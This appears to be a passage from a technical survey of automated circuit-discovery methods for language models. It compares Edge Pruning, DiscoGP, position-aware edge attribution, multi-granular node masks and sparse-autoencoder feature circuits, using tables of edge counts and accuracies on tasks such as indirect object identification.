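| Found with the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

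Each circuit has less than 0.04 per cent of the edges, yet comes within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on the kind of prompt it was trained for. The two circuits share 653 edges, which is 62.7 per cent of the smaller one, while two random sets of these sizes would share less than one edge on average. Each circuit also works fairly well on the other kind of prompt, and so do the shared edges alone.

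Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism explains much of the performance in both settings. The overlap supports this, but any circuit may need some of the shared edges just to answer "True" or "False". Finding a circuit for an unrelated question with the same two answers would show how many. The few-shot circuit also scores 87.25 per cent on few-shot prompts, compared with 68.25 per cent for the shared edges alone, so a good part of the mechanism isn't shared.

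The circuit agrees with the full model less often than you would expect from their accuracies. On instruction prompts, the two have nearly the same accuracy but give different answers to one expression in ten. Each gets some expressions right that the other gets wrong.

Each of the two runs used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours, or some 1,100 GPU-hours. The result was a circuit of more than a thousand edges, and Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that circuits this large are still difficult to interpret. They interpreted only a small region of the few-shot circuit. In an expression of the form "a or b", head 8.16 attends from "or" back to the last token of a. Head 10.24 attends from b back to "or" and reads what head 8.16 wrote there. Together, the two heads gather the information needed to compute the value of the expression.

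The same pattern appears when *a* is itself a long expression in brackets, whose value the model may not have computed yet. Bhaskar and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the model guesses the value of *a*, continues the calculation, and checks the guess later, which would let it do two steps at once.

### Sheaves: circuits that must work alone

Edge Pruning replaces the signal on each removed edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt that closely matches the original. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* that these replacement signals still account for much of the circuit's performance. On IOI, they compared the signal on each edge for the clean and the corrupted prompt. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.996, compared with 0.597 when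 the corrupted prompt was an unrelated sentence.

They therefore require everything outside the circuit to be zero. They use the term "sheaf" for a set of edges and weights that can still do the task under this condition, and DiscoGP is their method for finding one.

The similarity figures are weaker evidence than they look, because two signals can be nearly parallel and still differ in the respect that matters, such as which name comes next. A circuit found with resample ablation contains only what distinguishes the two prompts, whereas a sheaf must also include what the model needs to process any English sentence. The choice between them depends on whether one wants to know how the model picks a name or which parts could perform the whole task.

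Wang, Variengien and colleagues found zero ablation noisy. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024), an earlier version of the DiscoGP paper, Yu and colleagues reply that the noise reflects weaknesses in the circuits, not in the test. But a mask may also keep an input only because setting it to zero would break the component that reads it, in which case keeping it is weak evidence that the task depends on that input.

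DiscoGP trains a mask for every edge and every weight. Each mask has a trained number l and gets its value from two random numbers, U₁ and U₂, between 0 and 1:

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂))/τ)

m = 1 if s is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Here τ is a constant that controls how sharply s changes, not ACDC's threshold. The model runs with m, so every edge and weight is fully on or fully off. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the gradient of s instead, which is called the straight-through estimator. The random term is distributed so that m = 1 with probability σ(l). An l of 2 keeps an edge on in 88 per cent of draws, and an l of −3 in 5 per cent.

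The training loss has three parts:

- **Fidelity** is −log of the probability that the sheaf gives to the full model's answer.
- **Completeness** is the average of −log of the probability of each possible answer when the sheaf is removed and everything else stays.
- **Sparsity** is the average of σ(l) over the edges plus its average over the weights.

DiscoGP's total loss is fidelity + λ_c × completeness + λ_s × sparsity. For IOI with two names, the completeness term is lowest, at 0.69, when the rest of the model gives each name a probability of 0.5. If the rest of the model still gave the right name a probability of 0.9, the term would be 1.20. The completeness term therefore penalises a sheaf that leaves a second working mechanism in the rest of the model. Edge Pruning's loss has no such penalty. After training, DiscoGP also deletes any edges and nodes that have no connection to the input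 or the output.

Yu and colleagues compared the methods in GPT-2 Small, zeroing everything outside each circuit. On IOI they obtained these results:

| Method | Edges kept | Weights kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of the rest of the model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 2.45% | all | 51.6% | 50.6% | 0.730 |
| EAP | 3.48% | all | 58.3% | 55.2% | 0.756 |
| Edge Pruning | 2.97% | all | 100% | 49.9% | 0.032 |
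| Weight masks only | all | 1.87% | 98.4% | 57.5% | 0.043 |
| DiscoGP | 2.03% | 1.79% | 100% | 49.2% | 0.020 |

DiscoGP also had the highest accuracy on six grammatical agreement tasks and a set of factual questions, though it tied with weight masks on one agreement task. On the factual questions, average accuracy was 93.1 per cent for DiscoGP, 90.4 per cent for Edge Pruning and about 1 per cent for ACDC and EAP.

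The low scores for ACDC and EAP are partly due to the test. Yu and colleagues describe both methods as using mean or interchange ablation, so zeroing everything outside the circuit removes signals that were present during the search. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC with zero ablation on IOI. The resulting circuits averaged 87.5 per cent accuracy but kept 6.8 per cent of the edges.

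The Edge Pruning row is also uncertain. Its accuracy, KL divergence and share of edges match those the 2024 version lists for DiscoGP with edge masks only, so the row may describe DiscoGP's own edge masks instead of the method of Bhaskar and colleagues.

Two sheaves can be merged by keeping every edge and weight that is in either one. On the agreement tasks, a merged sheaf was 80 to 100 per cent accurate on each of its two tasks. *CircuitTree* (2026) uses this modularity to transcribe speech. It trains DiscoGP circuits that each make a yes-or-no decision about a speech sound and combines them into a classifier for whole syllables. Another circuit determines the type of syllable.

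### Making the masks cheaper

The number of edge masks grows with the square of both the number of heads per layer and the number of layers. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) applies DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two models that turn recorded speech into vectors. Adding edge masks made HuBERT too large to fit on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory.

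Cutting some of the residual connections saved memory. When layers and heads per layer increase together, memory use then grows with the third power instead of the fourth. Accuracy in recognising vowels fell from 89.2 to 84.5 per cent in HuBERT but rose from 85.6 to 90 per cent in Wav2Vec 2.0. Cutting the connections into the MLP layers as well saved more memory, but accuracy dropped to 42.2 per cent for vowels in HuBERT and 8.3 per cent for consonants.

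Every method so far starts over for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove edges from the graph, with a reward for keeping the circuit faithful. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent could find faithful circuits for behaviours it had not been trained on, with no further search. Training it briefly on a new behaviour gave far smaller circuits than training from scratch.

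### Do masks find a mechanism or build one?

Training masks involves searching an enormous number of subnetworks for one with the right outputs, and the search could find one that the full model never uses in that way. Cao and colleagues had already found that training masks on a BERT with random weights could produce a fair score on tagging parts of speech.

Wei and colleagues ran the same kind of control on their speech models. In this table, the full encoders have a small trained classifier on top, while the random networks have a random classifier that stays fixed during training. All figures are accuracies on test recordings.

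| Task and model | Full trained model | Masks on the trained model | Masks on a random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 vowels, HuBERT | 79.8% | 89.2% | 77.3% |
| 15 vowels, Wav2Vec 2.0 | 55.3% | 85.6% | 74.3% |
| 24 consonants, HuBERT | 78.2% | 79.4% | 57.4% |
| 24 consonants, Wav2Vec 2.0 | 48.1% | 81.2% | 57.6% |

Guessing would give about 7 per cent for vowels and 4 per cent for consonants, so masks can build a good classifier out of random weights. Wei and colleagues reply that if masks merely built circuits out of noise, random networks should do as well as trained ones, but they usually score about 10 points lower, and sometimes as much as 25. This gap shows that the trained weights contribute something, but not that the masks uncover a computation the model was already performing. On Wav2Vec 2.0, the masked model recognises vowels 30 points better than the full one, so it can't just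 be reproducing what the full model does. Wei and colleagues say that training the masks adapts the model somewhat like fine-tuning does.

A tiny IOI sheaf suggests how this can happen in a language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues found three edges common to their IOI sheaves that reach 86.7 per cent accuracy with everything else set to zero. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which in the full model attends to "John" and lowers its score. In the sheaf, its queries and keys receive only zeros, so it must attend equally to every position. If it still lowers the score of each name it reads, it lowers the score of "Mary" about twice as much as that of "John", because "Mary" occurs twice. The head would then favour "John", the right answer, which it works against in the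 full model.

The full model depends on these edges in some way. Zeroing just one of them leaves its accuracy above 99 per cent, but zeroing any two cuts it to about 31 per cent. In a simple chain, cutting one link would be enough to cause that drop, so the full model must be using the edges differently from how the sheaf uses them.

Training has more room to build something new when it can adjust more of the model and has to match less of its output. DiscoGP can switch tens of millions of individual weights on or off in GPT-2 Small, whereas Edge Pruning can switch only tens of thousands of edges. Edge Pruning's KL loss also makes the circuit match the full model's probabilities for every token, not just its answer. When Chen, Jin and colleagues replaced this loss with one that rewards only the right answer, the smallest overlap between IOI circuits from different random starts fell from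 34 to 6 per cent of the edges in either circuit. Matching all the probabilities evidently rules out many alternatives, though many different sheaves can perform one task, as a later section discusses.

Even with the KL loss, a circuit may do the task without reproducing the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* ran Edge Pruning on 13,000 IOI prompts and obtained circuits of 256 to 268 edges. The circuits chose the right name on 94 to 99 per cent of the prompts GPT-2 Small gets right, depending on the ablation. They chose the wrong name on only 11 to 18 per cent of the prompts it gets wrong, and the right name on the rest. The circuits therefore leave out most of what causes the model's errors. The manual IOI circuit also misses most of the errors, so training masks isn't the only cause. Errors also made up just 1 per cent of the training prompts, so failing to reproduce them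 had little effect on the loss.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested more directly whether a circuit relies on the same edges as the model. They removed each edge of a circuit twice, once from the circuit and once from the full model, and measured the KL divergence each time. On all four tasks, every edge that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit. Some edges mattered slightly to the circuit but not at all to the model, perhaps because the circuit lacks the model's backups. The test covers only edges the masks kept, so it would miss any important edge they dropped. It also doesn't show that an edge carries the same information in both. Bhaskar and colleagues advise checking anything learned from a circuit on the full model, whichever method was used to find the circuit.

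## What changes when heads are split by query, key, value and token position?

Masks, gradients and edge-by-edge tests are all ways to search a graph that the researcher defines beforehand, so the resulting circuit can only show distinctions that the graph contains. Two common refinements are to give each attention head separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, and to give each token position its own copy of every component.

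### Counting the edges of GPT-2 Small

In the simplest graph, the nodes are the embedding, the 144 heads, the 12 MLP layers and the output. With layers numbered from 0, a head in layer *l* can read from the embedding and from the 12 heads and one MLP in each earlier layer, so it has 1 + 13*l* incoming edges. The MLP in the same layer can also read from that layer's 12 heads, so it has 13 + 13*l*. The output can read from every other node.

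| Edges | Sum | Whole heads | Query, key and value split |
|---|---|---|---|
| into heads | 12 × (1 + 14 + 27 + … + 144) | 10,440 | 31,320 |
| into MLPs | 13 + 26 + 39 + … + 156 | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| into the output | 1 + 144 + 12 | 157 | 157 |
| inside heads | 144 × 3 | – | 432 |
| Total | | 11,611 | 32,923 |

Splitting triples the number of edges into heads and adds three internal edges per head, one for each input. The total is 32,923, the number Conmy and colleagues use for ACDC. The same rule gives 1,377 edges for their Docstring model and 305 for their two-layer model, both of which have eight heads per layer and no MLPs.

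Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the query, key and value inputs together. Their graph of Pythia-160M has 11,467 edges, 144 fewer than GPT-2 Small's, even though the two models have the same number of layers and heads. Pythia runs each layer's heads and MLP in parallel, so the MLP can't take input from those heads. Sparsity figures from different papers are hard to compare because the total number of edges depends on the model and on whether its heads are split. At 98 per cent sparsity, a GPT-2 Small circuit has about 232 edges with whole heads and 658 with split heads.

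### Where a head looks and what it copies

At position *t*, a head's output is

z = W(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ)

where v₁ to vₜ are the values at the positions so far, W is the head's output matrix, and the weights a₁ to aₜ come from applying a softmax to the products of the query at *t* with each key. An edge into the query or the key can only change the weights, and so where the head looks. An edge into the value can only change what it copies.

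The S-inhibition and name mover heads of the IOI circuit show why this matters. Suppose a name mover at the final "to" attends only to "John", with a raw attention score of 2, and the first "Mary", with a score of 0. Suppose also that it adds to each name's logit in proportion to the attention that name receives. Without the signal from an S-inhibition head, both scores would be 0. The corrupted prompt contains other names, so values from it don't raise the logit of either "John" or "Mary".

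| Edge removed | Attention to "John" and "Mary" | Added to "John" | Added to "Mary" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| S-inhibition head → query | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| embedding → value | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With whole heads as nodes, a search on the logit difference would find both edges equally important. The split shows that the S-inhibition head directs the name mover's attention, while the embedding supplies the name to copy. It also makes the circuit more specific. Of the 36 possible edges between four S-inhibition heads and three name movers in the split graph, the circuit needs only the 12 that lead into queries.

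A model can do much of the indirect object identification (IOI) task just by controlling where its heads attend. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models on IOI and found that one with two layers and a single head per layer performed about as well as a model with several heads. The two-layer model combined information across its layers mainly through queries and keys, which determine where a head attends.

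Splitting the inputs also exposes details that manual work left unspecified. The manual Greater-Than circuit connects all earlier layers to the queries of certain heads in the middle of the model. These connections would have made up more than half of the edges in the reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues derived from it, so they kept only the ones from the early MLP layers. The reference circuit's 262 edges therefore partly reflect their own choice.

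### One decision for every position

In the split graph, each edge is still either kept or pruned for the whole prompt. If the edge from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9 stays in the IOI circuit, it stays at "When" and "store" as well as at the final "to", the only position where S-inhibition heads such as 8.6 are known to act.

This can hide that one head does two jobs, as head 1.4 does in the Docstring model. Suppose a function's definition lists the arguments "size" and "shape" in that order, its documentation has just described "size", and the model has to produce "shape" after the next ":param". At the comma after "size" in the definition, head 1.4 attends to the tokens just before and copies "size" to the comma. Head 2.0 passes this on to "shape", which then carries the information that "size" came before it. At the final ":param", head 1.4 acts as an induction head. It attends to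 "size", the word after the previous ":param", and copies it to the end of the prompt. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 can then attend to the argument that comes after "size" and copy its name.

The researchers who worked this out by hand patched each head's output at each position separately. Conmy and colleagues split the heads by query, key and value but not by position, because the prompts are long and splitting by position would have made the search much slower. They acknowledge that ACDC's output alone can't reveal head 1.4's two jobs. Even a correct circuit without positions shows only that several signals enter and leave the head, not which input goes with which output.

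Mathwin and colleagues used ACDC to study a different task, in which GPT-2 Small completes "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" with "she". Their graph had separate nodes for "Sarah", "is", "person" and the two tokens of "isn't", and merged all other positions. Splitting by position let them see that, with 100 prompts and τ = 0.05, MLP 7 at "is" had more incoming edges than any other node.

Conmy and colleagues describe the path that the circuit suggests:

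1. At "Sarah", head 0.4 and the first MLP layer process the name.
2. At "is", heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend back to the name and bring in the information about it, which MLP 7 processes further.
3. At the end of the prompt, heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is" and write the pronoun.

Mathwin and colleagues confirmed that the heads attend to these positions when the model runs normally, and path patching gave further evidence for the route through "is". The model evidently collects information about the person at "is", a word that doesn't indicate gender, and later heads read it there. A search that merged all the positions might have found MLP 7, but couldn't have shown that it acts at "is".

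### How merging positions distorts the ranking

Merging positions can also change which edges a method selects. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens when a gradient method such as EAP adds up an edge's scores across the prompt's token positions. Three invented edges illustrate both.

| Edge | Scores at the individual positions | Sum | Largest absolute score |
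|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 at one position, −5 at another | 0 | 5 |
| B | 4 at one position | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0.5 at each of 12 positions | 6 | 0.5 |

Summing the scores across positions ranks the edges C, B, A, while taking the largest score at any position ranks them A, B, C. Edge A comes last in the summed ranking because its effects cancel, and edge C comes first because its many small effects add up.

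To see how often scores cancel in practice, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 Small on IOI twice, first by summing each edge's scores over the positions of each prompt, then by summing their absolute values. Among the top 1 per cent of edges, 17.1 per cent differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9 per cent when the same method was used on different subsets of the prompts. When they compared summing absolute scores with taking the largest one, 17.5 per cent differed, against 3.6 per cent for different subsets.

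The merged ranking can still be right despite these differences. If an edge must be removed at every position or at none, the sum is the right estimate of what removing it does, and edge A can be removed. The loss comes from being unable to keep an edge at one position while removing it at another.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that 7 to 13 per cent of the total attribution on their copying task cancelled when they summed it over token positions, across five Pythia models. Between 64 and 74 per cent of the total attribution was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction, so merging positions probably loses less on this task than on tasks whose steps are spread over the prompt.

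The scores were exactly zero at the 17 positions before the sequence repeats, because the clean and corrupted prompts are identical up to that point. Previous-token heads do their part of the copying at those positions, so a position-aware search on these prompts would have no basis for including that step. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore matters even more when heads are split by position.

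This check tested whether circuits for rare and common words use the same edges at different positions. For edges that two circuits shared, 5 to 7 per cent of the attribution was at different positions when the circuits came from words of different frequency, compared with 3 to 7 per cent when they came from repeated searches on words of similar frequency. The difference within each model was statistically clear but only one or two percentage points. The check did not include a search for circuits with separate positions, so such circuits might differ more.

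### Scoring edges by position

Haklay and colleagues' method, PEAP (position-aware edge attribution patching), scores most edges as EAP does, but keeps a separate score for each position. Only attention moves information between positions, and these edges can't describe that movement, so PEAP adds edges inside each head. For a head working at position *t*, the added edges connect that position to the query at *t* and to the keys and values at every position up to *t*.

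To score one of these edges, PEAP replaces that one query, key or value vector with its corrupted version and recomputes the head's output, including the softmax. With z for the head's clean output and z* for the new one, the score is

(z* − z) · ∂F/∂z

where F is the measure of the behaviour, as before. The calculation inside the head is exact, and only the effect of its output on the rest of the model is a straight-line estimate.

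In the name mover example, replacing the query lowers the logit difference from 0.76 to 0, a score of −0.76. Replacing the value at "John" gives −0.88. Replacing the value at "Mary" gives +0.12, because the head then stops adding to the wrong name's logit. Merging positions would combine the two values into a single score of −0.76 and hide the fact that the value at "Mary" lowers the logit difference.

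PEAP builds the circuit backwards from the output, much as Hanna and colleagues do for EAP-IG, but it starts at the last token position and can move to earlier positions along the new edges. It then deletes any node that has no path from the embeddings.

### Aligning prompts of different lengths

Averaging a position's scores over many prompts only makes sense if that position plays the same role in each of them. This holds for Greater-Than, where every prompt has the same template and number of tokens. But the IOI prompts come from 15 templates, so position 7 may be a name in one and a verb in another.

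Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, an ordered list of spans that together cover the whole prompt. For example, their hand-made schema for IOI divides one of its sentences like this:

When | John | and | Mary | went | to the store, | Mary | gave a drink | to

PEAP scores every edge on the actual tokens, then adds up the scores of all token edges that run between the same two components in the same two spans. Scores can therefore still cancel within a long span. PEAP averages these sums over the prompts and builds the circuit as if each span were one token. To test the circuit on a particular prompt, it expands each edge back to all the tokens in its spans.

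Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, also wrote schemas and applied them to each prompt. It received either the prompts alone or the prompts with a marker on each token that strongly affected the studied model's output, as measured by the gradient at the token's embedding. On Greater-Than, the version without markers put all four digits of the first year into one span. The version with markers separated the first two digits from the last two, as the hand-made schema did. The studied model has to compare the last two digits with its answer, and the small circuits found with the schema without markers were less faithful.

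### What position-aware circuits gained

Haklay and colleagues compared position-aware circuits with EAP circuits that use each edge at every position. They used 500 prompts to find the circuits and another 500 to measure how often a circuit's most likely next token matched the full model's. They tested Greater-Than and IOI in GPT-2 Small, and IOI and a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B. In all four cases, position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges, and on Greater-Than they were about as faithful with orders of magnitude fewer. Schemas written with the markers did about as well as those written by people.

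Part of the saving comes from how edges are counted. An edge that matters at one of 12 positions counts once in a position-aware circuit, while a circuit without positions has to include it at all 12. Leaving out the other 11 copies still makes the circuit easier to interpret. But the comparison doesn't show that PEAP finds better components, or that it would beat trained masks or EAP-IG, which the comparison left out.

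Small position-aware circuits can also fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. The gender bias test used sentences like "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by "The pronoun she refers to the". Haklay and colleagues kept only prompts where Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped wrong answer, "nurse". Some small circuits gave the right answer on a substantial share of these prompts, but the wrong answers returned as the circuits grew. The effect was stronger when positions were separate. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components push towards both answers, so the balance between the answers changes with the number of edges.

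### The price of a finer graph

For IOI prompts, the position-aware graph of GPT-2 Small has an average of 593,474 edges, 18 times as many as the graph split only by query, key and value. The position-aware graph of Llama-3-8B has about 25.7 million edges on the same task. ACDC would have to test most of these edges one at a time, so splitting every position is practical mainly for gradient methods, whose estimates for single edges are often poor.

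Separating positions also limits a circuit to prompts that fit its schema, which requires the same spans in the same order. Haklay and colleagues therefore had to search for circuits separately in IOI sentences where the right name comes first and in those where it comes second. A schema covering both would have to put the two names into one span, mixing signals that the circuit is supposed to keep apart. Tokenization can also rule out comparing models. GPT-2 Small splits the years in Greater-Than into two pairs of digits, but Llama-3-8B splits them into three digits and then one. Llama-3-8B never gave a valid answer to prompts ending in the first two digits of a year, so Haklay and colleagues couldn't study it on this task.

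Splitting queries, keys and values less than triples the number of edges and works on any prompt, so there is little reason to skip it unless time is very short. Splitting positions is worth the extra work when a component may do different things at different positions, as head 1.4 does. Mathwin and colleagues compromise by separating a few tokens and merging the rest, which keeps the search manageable but requires the researcher to guess beforehand which tokens matter. They could discover the role of "is" only because they had given that word its own nodes.

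## Should the units be neurons or learned features instead of heads?

Splitting heads by input and by position still leaves each MLP layer as a single node. In GPT-2 Small, such a layer has 3,072 hidden units, which most researchers call neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and puts it through a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector of its own by that activation and adds the result to the stream. Apart from a constant, the layer's output is therefore

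a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₃₀₇₂w₃₀₇₂

where each a is a neuron's activation and each w is the vector that neuron writes. Any term in this sum could be a node, just as a head's output can. What stops most pruning methods is the number of edges.

### The number of edges between neurons

GPT-2 Small has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 MLP neurons. There are 66 ways to pair an earlier MLP layer with a later one, and each pair has 3,072 × 3,072 possible connections, which makes about 623 million edges between neurons. That is nearly 19,000 times the 32,923 edges in the graph of heads and MLP layers, even without counting connections between neurons and heads.

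With neurons as the units, Edge Pruning would need more than five times as many masks as GPT-2 Small has parameters. ACDC would need about 11 years to test the edges between neurons at the speed it reached on 200 IOI examples in Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison. Conmy and colleagues did run ACDC with single neurons as nodes, but only on tiny models compiled with Tracr.

### Masks on blocks, heads and neurons at once

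Masks on nodes avoid this problem, because their number grows in line with the number of neurons instead of its square. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* trains masks of six kinds in a single run:

| Unit | Number in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|
| Attention block (all the heads in a layer) | 12 |
| MLP block | 12 |
| Attention head | 144 |
| Coordinate of a head's output | 9,216 |
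| Hidden unit of an MLP | 36,864 |
| Coordinate of an MLP's output | 9,216 |

That comes to about 55,000 hard concrete masks, the same kind Edge Pruning uses. Each mask blends a unit's clean and corrupted values, so the software runs the two prompts side by side, layer by layer. Because all later components receive the same blend, the model can keep its ordinary shared residual stream instead of storing a list of earlier outputs as Edge Pruning does.

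Training minimises

(1 − λ) × (faithfulness loss + task loss) + λ × sparsity loss

The faithfulness loss is the KL divergence of the circuit's output from the full model's. The task loss is a chosen margin minus the circuit's logit difference, or zero if the logit difference is above the margin. With a margin of 4, a logit difference of 3 gives a loss of 1, while differences of 4 and 10 both give 0. The sparsity loss penalises open masks, much as in Subnetwork Probing, but with a separate scale for each kind of unit so that the 36,864 hidden units don't outweigh the 144 heads. The researchers chose a λ between 0.7 and 0.95 for each task and model.

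After training, a unit stays if its mask is above zero in more than half of the draws. Removing a unit also removes everything inside it, so removing an MLP block removes all 3,072 of its hidden units and all 768 of its output coordinates, whatever their own masks are.

This table compares the resulting circuits in GPT-2 Small with those from Edge Pruning:

| Task and method | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | MLP hidden units removed | KL divergence | Accuracy |
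|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 43.05% | 0% | 0% | 0.169 | 0.952 |
| IOI, node masks | 76.4% | 50% | 73.6% | 0.466 | 0.958 |
| Pronouns, Edge Pruning | 72.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.070 | 0.988 |
| Pronouns, node masks | 77.8% | 75% | 91.1% | 0.337 | 0.984 |
| Greater-Than, Edge Pruning | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0.044 | 0.970 |
| Greater-Than, node masks | 93.8% | 50% | 90.9% | 0.048 | 0.992 |

The node masks did best on Greater-Than, where only nine heads remain and the KL divergence is almost the same as Edge Pruning's. The circuit has MLPs in the first two layers and the last four, a few heads in layer 0 and layers 6 to 9, and nothing in layers 2 to 5. This resembles the manual circuit, in which middle-layer heads carry information from the first MLP layer to the last ones.

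On IOI and the pronoun task, the circuits are much less faithful than Edge Pruning's. The higher accuracy on IOI is six more correct answers in 1,000 test prompts. The task loss pushes the circuit towards the right answer even when the full model is unsure or wrong, which may explain why a less faithful circuit can be just as accurate. The IOI circuit's average logit difference is 5.0, compared with 3.6 for Edge Pruning's.

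The IOI circuit also differs from the manual one. It keeps 34 heads, but none in layers 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 11, so it lacks at least eight of the 26 heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found, including both previous-token heads. The two circuits need not match, because the corrupted prompts were different and the manual study left every MLP layer intact. But the pruned circuit may also do the task in a way the full model doesn't.

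*Multi-Granular Node Pruning* concludes that MLPs dominate IOI, while most can be pruned for Greater-Than. Both circuits keep six of the 12 MLP blocks, so the block counts don't support this contrast. The circuits differ in how many hidden units they keep, 26 per cent for IOI and 9 per cent for Greater-Than.

Training the node masks on GPT-2 took 6.3 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 17.6 for DiscoGP, 33.4 for Edge Pruning and 72.8 for EAP. EAP used so much because the software loaded the whole dataset as one batch, which a user could avoid.

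The lower memory use made it possible to prune Llama 3.1-8B on a single 40-gigabyte GPU. The masks removed 91 per cent of its heads and 28 per cent of its MLP blocks for IOI, and about 95 per cent and 41 per cent for the pronoun task. These results show that node masks scale to larger models, but not that they find smaller circuits there than other methods would, because the researchers considered those methods too computationally demanding to run on Llama.

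### Fewer nodes or fewer edges?

The zeros for Edge Pruning in the table come from how *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* counts nodes. It counts a node as removed only if the remaining edges leave it isolated. An MLP block with one useful edge in and one out therefore counts as fully kept, including all its hidden units. Edge Pruning has no masks for hidden units, so it could not have removed them individually.

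Edge Pruning finds smaller circuits than the node masks for IOI and the pronoun task when size is measured in edges instead of nodes. Its IOI circuit has 82 heads and 12 MLP blocks, connected by about 1,720 edges. The node masks leave 34 heads and six MLP blocks but don't select the edges between them, so every possible connection counts, for a total of 2,066. The difference is larger for the pronoun task, where Edge Pruning leaves about 370 edges and the node masks leave about 1,750. Greater-Than is the only task where the node masks leave fewer edges as well as fewer nodes.

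A second round of pruning, this time on edges, can identify some of the connections between the remaining nodes. In another run on IOI, the node masks left 6.6 per cent of the edges. Pruning edges within that circuit reduced this to 2.9 per cent, while accuracy fell from 0.984 to 0.961 and the KL divergence hardly changed. The second round took only 1.3 gigabytes of extra memory because the first round had already removed most nodes. These edges run between heads and MLP blocks, so the connections between individual neurons remain unknown.

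### What counts as a neuron

The last three rows in the table of masks all describe units that researchers sometimes call neurons. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) explicitly defines the term for its software, CircuitKIT. An attention neuron is one coordinate of a head's output. An MLP neuron is by default one of the coordinates in which the MLP reads from and writes to the residual stream, but a different setting makes it one of the hidden units, which is what most researchers mean by the term. GPT-2 Small has 9,216 MLP neurons under the default and 36,864 under the other setting. ACDC in CircuitKIT works only on whole heads and MLP layers.

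The kind of MLP neuron used as the unit can matter more than the pruning method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that, for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of MLP hidden units were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP output coordinates.

The formula at the start of this section suggests why. A single hidden unit writes a vector that usually has non-zero entries in most of the output coordinates, so if a behaviour depends on that unit, a circuit made of output coordinates needs hundreds of nodes to carry what the unit produces. The researchers add that the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which encourages training to line up meaningful quantities with single units, whereas nothing comparable acts on the output coordinates.

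### Circuits made of learned features

Even a hidden unit may be hard to interpret. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda write in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that if a concept is a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, a circuit that follows the concept through an MLP layer can become too large to analyse.

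A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes a vector x from inside the model and rewrites it as

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant + error

The directions d are fixed after training, and there are usually many more of them than x has coordinates. The numbers f depend on the input. Training penalises both the error and large values of f, so only a few of these numbers are above zero for each input. Each term is a learned feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts where it is active. Because the right-hand side is a sum, each feature can be a node in a circuit, and so can the error.

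Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, build circuits from such features. They argue that heads and neurons are too polysemantic for many practical uses of circuits. To score a feature, they use a form of integrated gradients:

score = (f on the clean prompt − f on the corrupted prompt) × average of ∂F/∂f

F is the logit difference, and the average covers several steps as the feature moves from its corrupted value to its clean one. EAP-IG instead blends the corrupted and clean token embeddings and computes all later activations from the blend. The circuit consists of all features and error terms that score above a threshold. To test the circuit, one sets every feature outside it to its average value.

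In their subject-verb agreement benchmark, the model has to choose "does" over "do" after "The athlete that the managers like", although the nearest noun is plural. A circuit made of heads could show which heads bring information about the subject to the verb. A circuit made of features could also show what information they bring, for instance by including one feature for singular subjects and another for relative clauses.

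O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, instead use learned features to find attention heads quickly. They train one small autoencoder on the outputs of all the heads in GPT-2 Small, using five prompts that require the task and five corrupted ones. For each head and prompt, they keep only the index of the most active feature, called a code. A head's score is the share of its distinct codes that occur only on the task prompts. If a head uses codes 4 and 17 on task prompts and codes 17 and 32 on corrupted ones, only code 4 of the three is unique to the task, so the score is 1/3. Heads above a threshold form the circuit.

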